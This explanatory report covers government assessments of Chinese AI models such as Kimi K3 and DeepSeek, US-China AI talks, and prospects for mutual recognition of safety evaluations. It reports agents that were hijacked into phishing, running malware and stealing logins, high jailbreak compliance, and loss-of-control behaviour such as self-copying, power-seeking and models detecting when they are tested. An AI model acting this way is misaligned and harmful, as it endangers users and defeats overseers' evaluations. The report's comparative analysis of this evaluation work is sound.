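Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, so defenders had a result four days before the planned release. Because the weights were not yet available, the evaluators had to use a hosted version and could run only some of their tests. They did not say how they got access or whether Moonshot helped.

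*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%. On a simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Shen read the results as challenging Washington's anxiety about Chinese open models.

That reassurance didn't last long. Moonshot announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 24 October and released its weights in November. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network. UK AISI thinks open models still lag closed ones by about as long as before, but anyone can now download a model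 that is much better at hacking than those available in July.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot, the developer, measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. The reduction may well have had some effect despite UK AISI's result, since attacking a network also takes other skills and UK AISI did not test an unreduced version. But a foreign government mainly needs to know what the released model can still do, and it can't determine that from Moonshot's description of its precautions.

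### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, was the first big American report on Chinese models, and it covered much more than hacking. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, some of them private.

| Subject | Main finding |
|---|---|
| **Ability** | The best US model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best |
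| **Cost** | One US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance |
| **Hijacking** | Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than US ones to follow an attacker's instructions |
| **Jailbreaks** | With a common jailbreak, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests; the US models answered 8% |
| **Political narratives** | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives |
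| **Adoption** | Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025 |

The hijacking test is probably the most useful for a business. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details, all of which could happen to a company with no interest in Chinese politics.

The political test is harder to interpret because a US government agency had to decide which of the Party's claims were inaccurate or misleading, and some of those decisions will be more contentious than others. The results also depend on the language of the question. In December 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of another Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, using an expanded set of questions. Its answers to questions in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English and less in Spanish and Arabic. A Spanish company would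 therefore learn little from the Chinese score. CAISI warned against comparing these figures with those in the DeepSeek report.

The finding on cost changed with DeepSeek's next major model, V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) found cheaper than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks. The evaluation, published in May 2026, included no political test, so it doesn't show whether the earlier finding on narratives still held. It came out a month before the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing capability reports, so that instruction can't explain the omission.

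CAISI and DeepSeek also disagreed about V4 Pro's ability. DeepSeek's results put the model level with American models about two months old, while CAISI put it about eight months behind. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not have picked the ones where the model did badly. DeepSeek may also have measured correctly, but on tests that suited its model.

Chinese criticism has concentrated on American motives. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* mentions a 2026 state media article that accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. The accusation was about US policy in general, but the DeepSeek report could support it.

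### Safety or trade rivalry?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek report as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." CAISI compared the models' prices, which has no obvious safety purpose, because its instructions include studying the state of international competition and the adoption of foreign systems. Download figures are somewhat relevant to safety, because a flaw in a popular model affects more people, but Lutnick used the report to discourage people from buying Chinese AI.

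The measurements provide evidence on the other side. CAISI reported that V4 Pro was cheap, which did not help American companies selling rival models. The Kimi K3 assessment had a British co-author with less to gain from American sales. The assessment's main result made it harder to portray Chinese models as an immediate threat, although it also reflected well on the American developers.

Rivalry seems to have influenced which models CAISI tests and how officials announce the results more than the scores themselves. Readers who distrust Lutnick can still use the hijacking results. They can also check some of CAISI's work, because the models' weights and many of the benchmarks are public. A Chinese institute that thinks CAISI made DeepSeek look worse than it is could rerun the public tests and publish its own scores.

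### How the EU reaches foreign developers

The EU can ask developers for their own test results, which CAISI can't download. Under Article 54 of the AI Act, a developer outside the EU that offers a general-purpose model there must appoint a local representative, who keeps the technical documents and deals with the AI Office. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. A Chinese company that publishes a model trained above the compute threshold therefore needs a representative, even if the model is free.

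Enforcing this could be difficult. A company with no staff or income in Europe might ignore a fine, and restricting its model would mainly hurt the European businesses that have built products on it. Alibaba, which sells cloud services in Europe, has more to lose than a laboratory that only posts model weights online.

There is little public evidence that Chinese developers have engaged with the AI Office. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu had not signed the Code of Practice as of January 2026, although DeepSeek's December release policy covers similar risks.

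### The international network and China's alternatives

The institutes that test AI for Western governments and some of their partners already work together. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US launched their network in November 2024. In their first joint exercise, they tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, hallucinations and performance in different languages. Later exercises included AI agents. The exercises were meant to improve testing methods, not to approve models, and no member has to accept another's results. More recently, the network published a list of key practices and open questions, according to NIST.

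China is not a member, and has focused on the United Nations and organisations of its own. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in July to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively based in Shanghai. The same month in Geneva, CAICT launched an initiative to pool evaluation methods and benchmarks worldwide. According to AI Safety in China, the United States called the UN's new scientific panel on AI an overreach and said that "AI governance is not a matter for the UN to dictate."

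Experts from the two sides still meet. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, describes a meeting that the China AI Safety and Development Association organised in Shanghai in July. More than 70 people, including visitors from the UK and the US, discussed evaluation methods and mutual recognition of standards. Andrew Yao, who helped found the association, told them that AI safety can't be achieved in isolation and called for evaluations that others can reproduce.

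### The US–China dialogue

The first official talks between the US and China on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the US to lift export controls. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the two governments held no further AI talks until 2026. During President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed to resume the talks, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026).

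Chinese and US teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold the next round of talks in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the visit produced no formal AI agreement and that US officials had announced the plan for the channel before the leaders met.

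Testing became part of the US-China agenda in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release," according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He linked this to Trump's meeting with Xi at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November.

It isn't clear from public reports whether the November round took place. On 24 November, five days after the summit, a caption in the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described it as due that month. The caption accompanied Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, which suggests that the talks should next cover what developers have to do before they release a system.

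The incident channel also lacks basic details. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues that the two sides first need to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then have to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what to share and what happens to a side that fails to report. Without these rules, either government could decide that an embarrassing incident was too minor to mention.

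A working channel could also carry test results. If CAISI found a dangerous ability in a Chinese model a few days before its weights were due to be released, it could warn Beijing while a delay was still possible. Chinese officials might suspect a trick to hold back a competitor, so the warning would need to include enough evidence for them to check it.

Some doubt that the talks will get that far. McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing won't negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and that Washington should keep the talks narrow and use export controls to put as much pressure on China as it can. That pressure might make China take the talks seriously. But export controls were what the Chinese delegation wanted to discuss in 2024, so more pressure might instead turn the talks into another argument about chips.

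### What mutual recognition would need

Zhou Bowen, who chairs WG9, the Chinese standards group for AI safety, has called for countries to explore recognising each other's evaluation results. Countries already do this for some products. For example, a laboratory in one country tests telecoms equipment, and the regulator in another accepts the certificate.

For that to work, a regulator has to need the certificate. None of the three systems requires an official pass on hacking or biology before a company releases a model, so there is nothing yet for a foreign result to replace. For now, recognition could only mean that a government believes a foreign result enough to act on it or to skip its own test. Even this would depend on four conditions, which the main subjects of testing meet to different degrees:

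| Condition | Hacking | Biology | Loss of control | Political content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared definition of the risk** | Mostly met | Mostly met | Partly met | Not met |
| **Comparable test conditions** | Partly met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| **Safe handling of test material** | Partly met | Not met | Mostly met | Met |
| **Trust in the tester** | Among allies | Among allies | Among allies | Not met |

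*Hacking* tests come closest to being comparable across all three places, because regulators and developers there worry about much the same attacks and can all run public tests such as ExploitBench. But their results can still differ if they run the tests differently. If a model has a 20% chance of completing an attack on each independent try, a tester who reports the average attempt will give it 20%, while one who counts any success in five tries will give it about 67% (1 − 0.8^5). Even close allies can publish figures that are hard to compare. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the frontier across five fields, while UK AISI put it five months behind on short hacking tasks. Both may be right, since they measured different things. Governments are unlikely to share tests that use unfixed flaws, because that would give a rival a list of them.

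In *biology*, the definition is less of a problem because the EU's Code and DeepSeek's policy both cover help with biological weapons. But a good test contains questions whose answers are dangerous, so sending it abroad could spread the knowledge that testers want to contain. Testers also use different methods, from counting a model's refusals to running trials with people. SecureBio works for both CAISI and the EU, which connects the Western tests, but China has no comparable link.

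Governments agree about *loss of control* mainly in general terms. China's 2024 framework described an AI that obtains resources, copies itself and seeks power, while the EU's Code refers to whether people can still direct, change or shut down a model. These descriptions overlap, but a model that quietly ignores an instruction might fit the EU's and not China's. Tests for loss of control would be fairly safe to share because they contain no instructions for making a weapon. Their results are harder to trust, because models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

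Any agreement on testing should exclude political content. Chinese regulators want models to avoid damaging the country's image, whereas CAISI's test marked models down for agreeing with the Chinese Communist Party's claims. The same answer about Taiwan could therefore pass a Chinese test and fail an American one. Better measurement wouldn't resolve this, because the two governments disagree about which answers are acceptable.

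Sharing results also requires trust, which more research can't supply. China's industry ministry promotes the companies that CAICT tests, and CAISI belongs to a department that called Chinese models adversary AI, so neither government has much reason to trust the other's results. But they could start with results that don't depend on trust. Each country's institute could test the same two open-weight models, one Chinese and one American, on the same public hacking benchmark, with the number of attempts and the computing budget fixed in advance. If their scores differed, the engineers could compare logs and find out why before any regulator relied on the results.
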